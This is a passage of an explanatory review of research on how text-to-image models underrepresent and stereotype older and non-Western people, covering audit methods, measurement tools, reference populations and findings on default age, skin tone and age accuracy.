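# How text-to-image models portray older and non-Western people: the evidence and the causes

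## What does it mean for an image generator to misrepresent people?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written prompt. Many of these pictures show people who do not exist, and they appear in advertisements, stock photography, teaching materials and social media. Since the early 2020s, researchers have audited these models by sending them large numbers of prompts and counting the kinds of people in the resulting pictures. Those people tend to be young, light-skinned and good-looking. Old people and people from outside Europe and North America appear less often, and are sometimes shown as stereotypes rather than individuals.

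In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) sent the prompt "a person, photorealistic" 400 times to each of two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available that January (both companies now have newer ones). Software that estimates sex and age from a face classed 99% of Google's people as women and 64% of OpenAI's as men, with average ages of 28 and 31. Balestrio also tried three near-synonyms of "a person", such as "someone" and "a human being". Across all 3,200 images, the software labelled 96% of the faces White, and there were hardly any children or old people. The prompts don't specify these traits, but a model has to give its person some age, sex, skin tone and looks. Whatever it supplies when the prompt leaves them open is its default appearance.

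To call that default a misrepresentation, we also need a real population to compare it with and a measurement tool that works on generated faces.

### How a generator is made

Text-to-image models learn from pictures from the web with text attached. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) describes how the non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, the open dataset used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. LAION took image links and alternative text (the description that a site's author attaches to a picture) from web pages in the Common Crawl archive, producing 5.86 billion pairs. Developers have since become more secretive about their sources. Many also have a model write new captions. For *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote a long English caption for each of 800 million images. A model that sees only the picture can mention grey hair, but it can hardly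 mention that a woman is Peruvian unless her clothes or surroundings suggest it, so such captions may convey nationality mainly through descriptions of clothing and scenery.

Developers discard most of the image-text pairs they collect before training a generator. *Mage-Flow* (2026) started with about 10 billion pairs and kept 1.3 billion. Filters remove duplicates and unsafe or low-resolution images. Many developers also use an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores images for visual appeal. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) discarded every image that scored below 60.

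Training then connects words with pictures. The most common kind of generator, the diffusion model, learns by restoring images to which its developers have added random noise, using the captions as a guide. After this long first phase, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of images. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists preference tuning as the next stage. This is further training that pushes the generator towards images that people like, or that a reward model, standing in for those people, scores highly. *CRAFT* (2026) generated images from 10,000 prompts and rewritten versions of them, scored the results with three automatic judges, and used the scores to select images for more training.

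A product may rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it, usually with a language model that adds detail. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a research system that rewrites "a doctor" as separate requests for doctors with light, medium and dark skin. The generator then produces the image by sampling. A diffusion model starts from fresh random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture each time, so auditors need hundreds of pictures. One sampling setting, classifier-free guidance, makes images match the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied.

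Auditors of commercial products see only the generated images, which don't reveal why a product returns too few old faces. Its developers may never have collected such faces, or may have filtered them out of the training data or tuned the model to produce fewer of them.

### Four different failures

People use the word "bias" for at least four faults, and a generator can have one without the others.

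The plainest form of misrepresentation is leaving some groups out by default. Among the 1,600 faces that Balestrio got from Google's generator, a race classifier labelled none as Black or Asian. Detecting this kind of absence requires counting across many images.

A generator can also leave out a group that the user asks for by name, which is a failure of prompt fidelity. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik, 2023) tested two generators that are now long out of date. One of them, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, returned white people for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator", and mostly Southeast Asian people for "East Asian garbage collector". A generator that returns a smooth-skinned woman of fifty when asked for a woman of eighty fails in the same way.

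Homogenisation means that generated members of a group look more alike than real members do. It is harder to catch because each image can be faithful to the prompt on its own. If a hundred images of "an Indian woman" each pass as an Indian woman, but all hundred could be sisters, the set still misrepresents Indian women. To measure homogenisation, researchers need a collection of real faces whose variation they can compare with that of the generated faces.

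Finally, the person may look right while the rest of the image follows a stereotype. Given Naik's prompt "Office in Ethiopia", both generators depicted a visibly poorer country than image search engines did. In *Going PLACES* (2026), which asked people in the Global South to look for harmful outputs, participants from Karnataka and Punjab reported images of children working when nothing in the prompt called for it.

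Fixing one of these faults can cause another. Adding a nationality to the prompt produces images of people who were missing before, but it may show them in a slum. An auditor who only counts how many people from each group appear would record an improvement and miss the stereotype.

The damage is usually called representational harm, which means harm done by how a group is shown or by its absence. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) contrasts it with allocational harm, where people lose access to an opportunity such as a job or a loan. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman and colleagues, 2023) divides representational harm into finer types for software that tags photographs. These include erasing a group, stereotyping it, demeaning it, and "reifying" it, which means presenting some visual trait as natural to the group. Absence by default is close to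 erasure, and homogenisation is close to reifying. All these harms are theoretical constructs, as *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) points out, so researchers have to infer them from something observable. A lopsided count of faces, for example, is evidence for a harm but doesn't establish that viewers suffer one.

### "Non-Western" and "older"

"Non-Western" covers most of humanity, including people in or from Asia, Africa, the Middle East, the Pacific and, for some authors, Latin America. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), an early study built around non-Western communities, worked only with South Asians. The label is crude because it groups people by where they are not from, and generators portray them differently. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, scored faces from 27 generators for attractiveness.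 Faces from prompts with the word "Korean" ranked first on one of three automatic measures, while "Nigerian" faces ranked last on all three. Scores differed even between overlapping labels, with "Nigerian" below "Black" and "Indian" below "South Asian". An average over all non-Western faces would hide these differences. The label also leaves out Black and Asian citizens of Western countries, whom generators also omit by default. When a study names a country, that name is better than "non-Western".

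"Older" is also defined inconsistently, though the problem is milder. Audits often use 60 as the threshold, while population tables tend to use 65, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### The instruments

The simplest way to measure who appears in generated images is to ask people to look at them. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated each generated figure's skin type and age band, and judged 74% of the images to show someone between 18 and 34. Human raters are slow, and they bring their own categories. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked 19 raters to sort faces by race. The raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

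Age estimators and race classifiers do the same job automatically, after training on photographs that people labelled. Wei and colleagues used a common one, FairFace. On real photographs, it identified race correctly 90% of the time. It chose the correct age band 73% of the time on average, and most of its errors were off by one band. It did so much worse on Latino and Indian faces that the researchers grouped them with Middle Eastern faces as "Others". This was reasonable, since human raters also had trouble with the same faces. Still, FairFace is weakest on faces that matter for studying how generators portray non-Western people.

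Nizam and Davis prefer skin-tone scales to racial categories because tone is visible in the picture, whereas race is a social category that nobody can reliably infer from a face. The six-type Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology, where it described how mostly white populations react to the sun, and it distinguishes poorly among dark skins. The newer Monk scale has ten tones, which its designer chose to span the world's range. PERLA has eleven and, unlike the other two, uses high numbers for light skin. All three depend on measuring colour, and Balestrio notes that lighting and camera alone can shift a face by more than one Monk step. Blush and warm foundation also make a face measure darker.

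Two instruments can therefore give quite different results for the same pictures. The race classifier labelled 1,535 of the 1,600 faces from Google's generator White. Yet 71% of the faces it generated for the prompt "a person" were Fitzpatrick type III or darker, and the average on the Monk scale was 5.1, about the middle.

Attractiveness scores come from people, or from models trained on people's ratings, so they reflect the raters' standards rather than an objective property of the face. Alvero and colleagues used three automatic measures, which correlated with one another at only 0.41 to 0.51 and with new human ratings at 0.48 to 0.61. Men scored slightly higher than women on one measure, while women scored almost a standard deviation higher than men on another.

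Any of these tools may work worse for some groups, or be biased for or against them, and then part of the bias that an auditor measures comes from the tool. Wei and colleagues' attractiveness classifier misclassified 23% of women and 9% of men, and 19% of older faces and 8% of young ones. Alvero and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing generated Black faces with photographs of Black people, and generated White faces with photographs of White people, so that any constant bias in the tool cancels out. The bias would not cancel if the tool made errors on synthetic faces of one group that it did not make on photographs of that group.

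### Compared with whom?

Even a perfectly accurate count of the people in generated images can be called too high or too low only in relation to a reference population. For pictures of workers, Naik used U.S. labour statistics, which describe one country. Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target. In their own experiments, they used worldwide statistics where a language model could supply reliable ones, and otherwise used equal shares of all six Fitzpatrick skin types, which match no particular population. They do not think any single target is correct, but they demand that whoever judges a generator declare the target first.

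A made-up case shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that 3 of 100 images of "a person" look 65 or older. If each image were an independent draw from a population in which a share *p* is that old, the probability of seeing three or fewer would be

$$P(X \le 3) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

FRED's *Population ages 65 and above for the World*, a World Bank series, gives the worldwide value of *p*, the share of people aged 65 and above. FRED's *Population ages 65 and above for Japan* gives it for the country that the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) ranks as the oldest. An auditor might also object that "a person" suggests an adult. Inter Press Service puts young people at about 29% of humanity, and excluding them raises the worldwide *p* to roughly 14%.

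| Reference population | Share aged 65+ | Expected in 100 images | Chance of 3 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1960 | 5.0% | 5 | 26% |
| World, 2024 | 10.2% | 10 | 0.7% |
| World without young people | about 14% | 14 | about 0.02% |
| Japan, 2024 | 29.8% | 30 | about 6 in a trillion |

The three old faces are unremarkable compared with the world population in 1960. With today's population, chance would produce so few only about once in 150 tries (0.7%), and chance can't explain the result if the comparison is with Japan. Estimates of the older share of the world's population differ slightly, with UNFPA, the UN's population agency, giving 10.3% for 2024 and the Census Bureau 10.5% for 2025, but the probability is at least 0.5% with either figure.

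Errors in the age estimator matter much more. If an estimator recognised only seven in ten people over 65 and classified the rest as younger, a sample of 100 people that matched today's world would appear to contain about seven people over 65. Three or fewer would appear 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so finding only three in a generator's images would no longer be significant evidence that it underrepresents older people.

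With enough images, even a trivial difference is very unlikely to arise by chance, so a tiny probability also does not mean a large gap. Wei and colleagues therefore report distances as well, including the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the generated and real shares of each group. With only two groups, over and under 65, this equals the difference in one group's share, which is 7 percentage points for the world and 27 for Japan.

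They also compared real data from eight generators, four Western and four Chinese, with different reference populations. Most of the eight produced far too many White faces relative to the world population. The excess in the Western generators shrank when the reference was the United States and Europe, so part of it was due to the choice of reference population. Most of the Chinese generators still drew fewer Asian faces than China's population would imply. The choice made no difference to the finding on age. All eight drew far too many people aged 20 to 39 and far too few old people, relative to both the world and the generator's home region.

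## Who appears when the prompt names no age or origin?

Within months of the public release of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in 2022, researchers began to audit how these models depict people by default. Developers have since replaced those versions, so the early results are historical, but they help show which defaults have lasted.

### The first audits

Naik collected 50 images of a "person" from DALL-E 2 and 50 from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and three crowdworkers labelled the person's apparent sex, race and age in each. At least 70% of the people from each generator looked White. DALL-E 2 produced mostly men (70%) and Stable Diffusion mostly women (66%). Most of DALL-E 2's people (76%) looked 18 to 40, while Stable Diffusion's varied more in age.

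A sample of 50 can show a large skew, but it provides very little information about small groups. The 76% has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. DALL-E 2 returned nobody who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, but a batch of 50 would include no Middle Eastern people about one time in 13 even if they made up 5% of the people a generator produced.

Naik also compared images of everyday scenes, such as weddings and parks, with images of the same scenes set in 12 named countries. When the prompt named no country, the images were usually closest to those set in the United States, Germany or Australia, and far from those set in Nigeria, Ethiopia or Papua New Guinea.

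Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, made a similar comparison for faces. They used CLIP, a model that converts an image into a long list of numbers, or vector. If two images are alike, their vectors $u$ and $v$ point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

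is close to 1. They compared 50 images of "a person" from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 of "a person from Europe", averaged the similarity over all 2,500 pairs, and repeated this for the other inhabited continents and for 27 countries. "A person" scored 0.71 with Europe and 0.68 with North America, but only 0.43 with Africa and 0.41 with Asia. The United States had the highest score of any country (0.77) and Papua New Guinea the lowest (0.31).

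CLIP compares whole images, including clothes and backgrounds, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of the people looked European. CLIP also has its own biases, which can distort the comparison. Ghosh and Caliskan respond that Stable Diffusion itself relies on CLIP, but that doesn't remove the problem. They give better evidence by also comparing image pairs by eye, and their judgements agreed closely with the scores. The evidence for "man" in their title is weaker than the evidence for "Western", since "a person" scored 0.64 with "a man" and 0.59 with "a woman".

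*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared generated portraits without assigning a race or sex to any face. The researchers first generated 2,040 images from prompts that combined terms for ethnicity and gender, and used software to sort these into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated portraits for 146 professions with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and matched each portrait to the cluster it most resembled. About 40% of the portraits fell into a single cluster, made up mainly of images from prompts for White men and prompts that did not specify gender.

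DALL-E 2 was the least diverse of the three models. In the United States, Black people hold 22% of the jobs in the fifth of professions with the most Black workers. Only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's portraits for those professions fell into clusters typical of prompts for Black people, compared with 16% to 17% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Luccioni and colleagues did not measure age.

### Words about character

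Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, did look at age. In October 2022 they generated 24 portraits of "a person" with each of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and rated the images themselves. All three produced mostly younger, lighter-skinned people. DALL-E 2's people were the least light-skinned, perhaps because OpenAI had recently changed the product to show more diverse people when prompts were vague. This is hard to reconcile with DALL-E 2's last place in *Stable Bias* a few months later. The change may have worked better for plain portraits than for professions, or OpenAI may have altered the product again. Luccioni and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether they were querying the same model from one day to the next.

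Fraser and colleagues then added adjectives from 16 pairs of opposites, such as "powerful" and "powerless", and generated 12 images for each adjective. None of these words specifies an age, yet all three generators tended to make a "likable" person young and an "unpleasant" person older. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney departed from human stereotypes by pairing warm traits with youth. In the North American surveys that the researchers used for their predictions, people rated the old as warmer than the young.

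Naik used DALL-E 2 to generate 50 images for each trait and got a partly different result. Words for caring and altruism produced more people over 60, and words for laziness and ambition produced people under 40. Fraser's findings about single adjectives are uncertain, though the averages over many adjectives are less so. Twelve images is a small sample, and the three raters agreed only moderately about age, scoring between 0.54 and 0.76 depending on the generator, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

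Later, larger tests confirm that a word about mood can change how old the person looks. Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 faces per emotion with each of eight open models. With no emotion in the prompt, 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 and 8% looked 40 to 59. When they added "angry", the share who looked 20 to 39 fell to 40% and the share who looked 40 to 59 rose to 54%. "Happy" changed the ages much less. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which compares Stable Diffusion 2.1 with version 3.5, reports that positive attributes in the prompt generally led to younger people, especially women. In version 3.5, "unhappy" people also looked older and less groomed, most clearly among women.

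### Two commercial generators in January 2026

In Balestrio's audit of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the results differed across four prompts that most speakers would treat as interchangeable. He kept the default settings except for resolution. In the table of results, higher numbers mean darker skin on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales and lighter skin on PERLA.

| Prompt | Generator | Women | Mean age | Monk mean (1–10) | PERLA mean (1–11) | Fitzpatrick I–II | Fitzpatrick IV–VI |
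|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | OpenAI | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.50 | 9.05 | 89.3% | 0% |
| | Google | 86.5% | 24.1 | 4.16 | 8.68 | 69.4% | 7.8% |
| a person | OpenAI | 36.2% | 31.2 | 3.52 | 8.90 | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| | Google | 99.0% | 28.1 | 5.14 | 7.82 | 28.4% | 17.9% |
| an individual | OpenAI | 8.0% | 32.9 | 3.85 | 8.75 | 90.1% | 0.8% |
| | Google | 89.8% | 25.3 | 4.46 | 8.05 | 51.3% | 24.5% |
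| someone | OpenAI | 72.5% | 29.0 | 3.42 | 8.91 | 93.0% | 0% |
| | Google | 99.5% | 28.5 | 4.49 | 8.51 | 69.2% | 11.0% |

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the sex of the people in OpenAI's images. Nearly all were men for "a human being", while almost three quarters were women for "someone". The wording hardly affected their skin tone, which measured as Fitzpatrick type I or II, the two lightest, about nine times in ten for every prompt. The people in Google's images had darker skin on average for all four prompts, and their skin tone varied much more with the wording, but the two darkest Fitzpatrick types made up no more than about 6% of the images for any prompt.

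OpenAI's skin-tone scores varied less than Google's on every prompt when measured on the PERLA scale, but not on the Monk scale. For "a person", the standard deviation of Monk scores was 1.48 for OpenAI and 0.61 for Google, whose faces clustered around the fifth tone. Part of the reason may be that the lightest Monk tones differ little in lightness, so small differences in hue can spread pale faces over several tones.

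The race classifier's results differed far less between the products. It labelled 38 of OpenAI's 1,600 faces Black, 6 Asian and 6 Latino. It labelled 65 of Google's faces Latino or Middle Eastern, and all the rest White.

### Could lighting explain the difference in skin tone?

Before measuring skin tone, Balestrio tried to remove the effects of the warm light and soft shadows common in generated portraits. His software first evens out contrast in the image's lightness and blends the result equally with the original. It then takes the brightest background pixels as white and adjusts the colours of the whole image to match. It selects the facial skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and sorts the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour. It averages the largest groups, adding one at a time until they cover at least 36% of the skin, and matches this average to the nearest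 tone on each scale.

The white-balance step can go wrong because a white wall in warm light and a cream wall in neutral light can produce exactly the same pixels, which the software will correct in the same way. If the wall is cream, the correction gives the face a false blue tint. With a photograph, someone could check the result by measuring the sitter's skin. A generated person has no real skin to measure, so a correction can at most recover the tone a viewer would perceive. Balestrio checked the corrected images by eye and found that most looked more consistently lit. A stricter test would run the same software on photographs of people with known skin tones, taken under lamps of different colours.

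Shadows can distort the averaging step. Suppose that 40% of the skin lies in shadow and forms one group, while the lit part splits into three groups of 20% each. Only the shadow group passes the 36% threshold, so the software reports the colour of the shadow. The contrast correction reduces this error, but by an unknown amount. The description of the last step also gives the measure of colour distance as plain Euclidean distance in one place and as CIEDE2000, a more elaborate formula, in another. The choice of formula could move borderline faces to a neighbouring tone.

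With 400 images per prompt, random errors of this kind would mostly cancel out, but a consistent difference in style between the two products would not. If Google's generator usually produces warmer or dimmer light than OpenAI's, and the correction removes only part of that difference, the people in Google's images will measure darker even when both generators depict the same skin tones. Lighting could explain the whole gap between the products for "an individual" (about 0.6 Monk steps) and "a human being" (0.7), because it can shift the measured tone of a real face by more than that. The gaps for "someone" (1.1) and "a person" (1.6) are harder to explain this way.

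Balestrio suggests make-up as another explanation, since most of Google's generated people are women and many of the generated women wear it. But his own figures give this little support. When the share of women among OpenAI's generated people rose from 1% to 73%, their average Monk score fell slightly, from 3.50 to 3.42, although make-up should have raised it. Google's generated people were at least 99% women for both "a person" and "someone", yet their average scores for the two prompts differ by 0.65. Make-up could explain that difference only if Google's generator applied more of it for one prompt than for the other.

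Google's default was probably more varied in skin tone, at least for some wordings, but it is much less clear that it was more varied in origin. The fifth Monk tone is still a fairly light beige, so the women pictured could be White and tanned or warmly lit, as the race classifier's labels imply. The classifier could also be wrong, since Balestrio did not check it on generated faces. A few dozen human raters could probably determine whether its labels are right.

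### Is there still one white default?

For those two American products, the answer is yes, judging by the race labels. Defaults differ widely among open models, which anyone can download and run. Wei and colleagues gave eight of them, released between 2023 and 2025, the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing". Three (Proteus, SANA and Kolors) produced more than 80% White faces, while Hunyuan-DiT, from China, produced about 90% Asian faces. The average across all eight was 49% White. The share of Black faces ranged from zero in SANA's 1,000 images to 20% for Qwen-Image and Wan2.1. The share of women ranged from 3% for Proteus to 95% for SANA.

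A developer's home country is a poor guide to its model's default. Kolors is a Chinese model, yet the people it generates by default are overwhelmingly White. Wei and colleagues measured how much models differ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For race, the divergence between the average Western model and the average Chinese model was 0.02. Between individual models, it averaged 0.31 within the Western group and 0.46 within the Chinese group. The comparison between groups exaggerates their similarity, because averaging four models hides the differences among them. Comparing individual Western models with individual Chinese ones would have been fairer. This problem does not affect the differences within each group, which are large.

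Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 all produced a larger share of White faces for Chinese prompts than for English ones. With Kolors, 46% of the people were women for English prompts but only 0.3% for Chinese prompts, although both were gender-neutral. An audit in English may therefore measure a different default from the one a model's main users see.

Separate counts by race and sex can also hide missing people. Young Black women are about 5.3% of the world's population by the researchers' estimate. They made up 1.3% of the generated faces on average, and four models produced none at all. In those four the cause is simple, since they hardly ever produced a Black person of any kind. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a stranger case. Its faces were 97.4% young (under 40), 17.2% female and 13.9% Black. If these traits were independent of one another, the expected number of young Black women in 1,000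 images would be

$$1000 \times 0.974 \times 0.172 \times 0.139 \approx 23.$$

It produced 6, far too few to be chance. Wan2.1 also fell short, producing 64 where independence predicts 93, even though its share was above the world's. Wei and colleagues count FLUX (19 against 25) and Qwen-Image (17 against 21) as further examples, but chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

### The default age

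The bias towards youth is much more consistent than the bias towards whiteness. In the same test, people who looked under 40 made up 79% to 100% of faces, depending on the model, and 92% on average, compared with 63% of the world's population. SANA produced nobody who looked 40 or older, and over 60% of its faces were White girls and young women classed as 10 to 19. Seven of the eight rarest combinations of age, sex and race across all the models were groups of old people. The age classifier is unlikely to have caused this, because it recognised old people comparatively well when Wei and colleagues asked the generators for people of a stated age.

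The problem shows little sign of fading. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade, found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex, but race and age remained the most skewed. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced better-looking images than version 2.1 but showed a narrower range of ages.

Naming an occupation in the prompt can raise the default age, more often for men than for women. In Naik's tests of DALL-E 2, at least 96% of the nurses and receptionists looked 18 to 40, and at least 78% of the chief executives and truck drivers looked 40 to 60. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined pictures of professionals made by two commercial generators, Ideogram and DALL-E 3. In Ideogram's pictures, 44% of the men showed some sign of ageing, such as grey hair or wrinkles, compared with 19% of the women.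 The people in DALL-E 3's pictures looked younger overall, and only one of the women showed any sign of ageing.

For more recent commercial products, the best figures are the mean ages in Balestrio's table, which range from 24 to 34. They come from a single piece of software, and a group with a low mean age can still include a few old faces. Balestrio does not count people by age band, so his figures are not directly comparable with population shares.

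Alvero and colleagues ran prompts without demographic terms through newer products, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. They estimated the apparent ages of the generated people, but used those estimates to adjust their comparisons of attractiveness between generated faces and photographs of real people. Human raters found the generated faces more attractive. There seems to be no published audit of default age in these newer products.

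## How accurately do the models portray older people?

Image generators show few old people unless users ask for them. When users do ask, the face may look the wrong age, or the age may be right but the picture a cliché, such as a woman alone in a dim room in a thick cardigan. Researchers check the age with estimation software. They study the clichés by comparing pictures of older and younger people, and the results depend much more than the age estimates do on who or what judges the pictures.

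### Does a requested age come out right?

In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) ran 12,960 prompts through each of three open models: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Epic Realism, a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for realistic photographs. Each prompt asked for a "photorealistic selfie photo" of a person of a stated age, nationality and sex. The prompts covered 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78, with 432 prompts for each age, and were split evenly between men and women.

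Two programs, the public MiVOLO-D1 and the proprietary JAM, then estimated the age of every face. The researchers' company uses JAM in production. A generated person has no true age, so the researchers treated the age in the prompt as the correct answer. The mean error in the table is the average gap in years between the requested and estimated ages, whether the estimate was higher or lower.

| Generator | Estimator | Mean error (years) | Correlation |
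|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Realism | MiVOLO-D1 | 2.99 | 0.984 |
| | JAM | 3.52 | 0.976 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | MiVOLO-D1 | 3.89 | 0.975 |
| | JAM | 3.58 | 0.986 |
| FLUX | MiVOLO-D1 | 5.26 | 0.959 |
| | JAM | 4.68 | 0.965 |

Errors of 3 to 5 years are small for most purposes, such as illustrating an article. If every generated person looked exactly their age, the faces would be too uniform, because some real people of 70 look 62 and others look 78. Gross errors were fairly rare. By JAM's estimates, 2% to 3% of the faces from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked more than 11 years too young, and 3% to 5% looked more than 11 years too old. MiVOLO-D1's estimates showed considerably more errors this large, especially among FLUX's faces.

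The results for old age are mixed. According to JAM, Epic Realism was off by 7.69 years on average for requested ages in the seventies, the largest error in any age band. FLUX was off by 3.67 years for the same ages, less than its 5.55 to 5.80 for people aged 40 to 59. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was most accurate for teenagers (off by 1.92 years) and got worse from age 50 upwards.

Novikov and colleagues also treat low correlations within an age band as a sign of trouble. FLUX's correlation between requested and estimated age was 0.965 overall, but only 0.20 for people in their thirties and 0.02 for people in their seventies. Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If the estimated age equals the requested age plus an independent error, the correlation is

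$$r=\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the requested ages and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. Ages spread evenly from 10 to 78 have a standard deviation of about 20 years, so errors with a standard deviation of 5 years give a correlation of 0.97. Ages within a single decade have a standard deviation of only about 2.9 years, and the same errors then give 0.50. A correlation of 0.5 within a band is therefore no worse than 0.97 over the whole range.

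FLUX's correlation of 0.02 is much too low for this to be the whole explanation. A generator that made everyone in their seventies look 74 would be off by only about two years on average, but its correlation within that band would be close to zero. FLUX probably does something similar, giving people the same "old" look throughout the decade. Epic Realism's correlation in that band was 0.50, so its people do look older at 78 than at 70, but most of them are probably off by about seven years in the same direction. The age estimator, JAM, detected this gradual ageing, so FLUX's low correlation is less likely to be just a failure by JAM to tell 71 from 78.

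Still, some of the error must come from the estimator. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their company's software is less accurate for older people than for those aged 20 to 50, and for women than for men. They suggest that appearance changes less from year to year in old age. They also report that JAM follows age more steadily on real photographs than on generated ones, but they give no error for real people in their seventies. Without that figure, there is no way to tell how much of Epic Realism's 7.69-year error comes from the generator and how much from the estimator.

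Differences by sex and region were small. In FLUX's images, men looked 2.18 years older than requested on average, and women 0.66 years older. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, men looked 0.26 years younger than requested on average, and women 1.10 years younger. Both models made women look slightly younger than men of the same requested age, though make-up could have skewed the age estimates. People in Epic Realism's images looked 1.95 years too young when the prompt named an African nationality and 2.62 years too young when it named an Asian one, while North Americans often looked too old. These are averages over every age from 10 to 78, so they could hide a larger gap among older people.

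Tools that start from a photograph of a real person have more trouble with age. *AgeBooth* (2025), which presents a method for making a given face older or younger, found that existing tools tend to copy too much from the photograph, so someone who should look 75 may have no white hair. Finer control seems possible. *Diffusion Templates* (2026) describes an add-on that takes age as a number from 10 to 90, trained on photographs resampled to balance the age groups. In the sample portraits, wrinkles deepen steadily as the number rises.

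Even when the estimated age is correct, the face may not be realistic. Age estimators respond to features such as wrinkles, so they could judge a caricature of an old man to be 75. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026) gives an example from Stable Diffusion 1.5 of an old man with harsh, high-contrast wrinkles and a severe expression. However, the prompt had asked for deep wrinkles, and the thesis looks at only a handful of images.

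### When is a picture of an old person ageist?

*Visual Ageism in the Media* (Loos and Ivan, 2018) introduced the term "visual ageism" for "visually underrepresenting older people or misrepresenting them in a prejudiced way". The paper was about television and advertising, where portrayals of older people had become more positive over time. The shortage of older people in text-to-image models' default images fits the underrepresentation part of the definition.

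It is hard to measure how accurately models portray details such as smiling, sitting down or wearing a scarf, because nobody knows what share of real people over 65 are doing these things at a given moment. Researchers instead compare generated images of older people with generated images of younger people. A difference between the two is not necessarily a prejudice, since older people are, for example, more likely to need glasses.

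A flattering picture can also be ageist. Psychologists distinguish hostile ageism, which treats older people as a burden, from benevolent ageism, which treats them warmly but assumes that they are incapable. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found benevolent ageism in 594 stories that three language models wrote about everyday topics such as online banking. The older characters often needed help from younger ones, who sometimes made their decisions for them, and even cheerful stories presented an older person's success as surprising. The visual equivalent might be a picture of a contented old woman in an armchair while her grandson works the tablet, which would be scored as positive in a study that counted only smiles.

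In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ageism*, Kamelski and Klinge (2024) interpreted 200 images of old people from several generators. They found that some images showed "an uncanny idealism" and others emphasised fragility.

### Old, white and male?

*Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (Martens, Virgin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's DALL-E 2 portrayed older people better in September 2023 than in late 2022. The team generated 164 images in each period from 31 short prompts written by a geriatrician, including "old man", "elderly", "lively old woman" and "dementia". They discarded pictures of young people and pictures without a readable facial expression, which left 153 images from 2022 and 147 from 2023. Ten evaluators, eight of them medical students, judged the sex, race, social class and main emotion of the people shown.

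In both years, evaluators saw mostly middle-class people and about five times as many White people as people of any other race. The average count of Asian people rose from 20 to 31, which the researchers report as significant (p = 0.004). However, their test treats the evaluators as the sample, so it shows that the evaluators agreed on the rise but not whether a new batch of images would show it too. If each image counts as one observation, the p-value is roughly 0.065, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

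Martens and colleagues found no improvement between their two batches of images and conclude that the technology is not learning to portray old age better. But both batches came from DALL-E 2, and a model does not change unless its developer retrains it or alters the product around it, so the result is poor evidence about later models. The study also doesn't show a bias towards old men. Evaluators counted about 1.2 men for every woman, but prompts that named a man outnumbered those that named a woman by 12 to 5. The gender-neutral prompts must have produced somewhat more women than men to bring the overall ratio so close to even.

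The surplus of men is much clearer with Midjourney. For *Age does matter*, Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues (2026) asked Midjourney 6.1 to show "a person" and "an older person" doing each of 91 everyday activities, taken from European time-use surveys and leisure research. They kept eight images per prompt, 1,456 in all. If an image showed no clearly visible person, looked unlike a photograph or missed the activity, they reworded the prompt and tried again. LLaVA-1.6, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, then assigned each person an age band, sex, race and expression.

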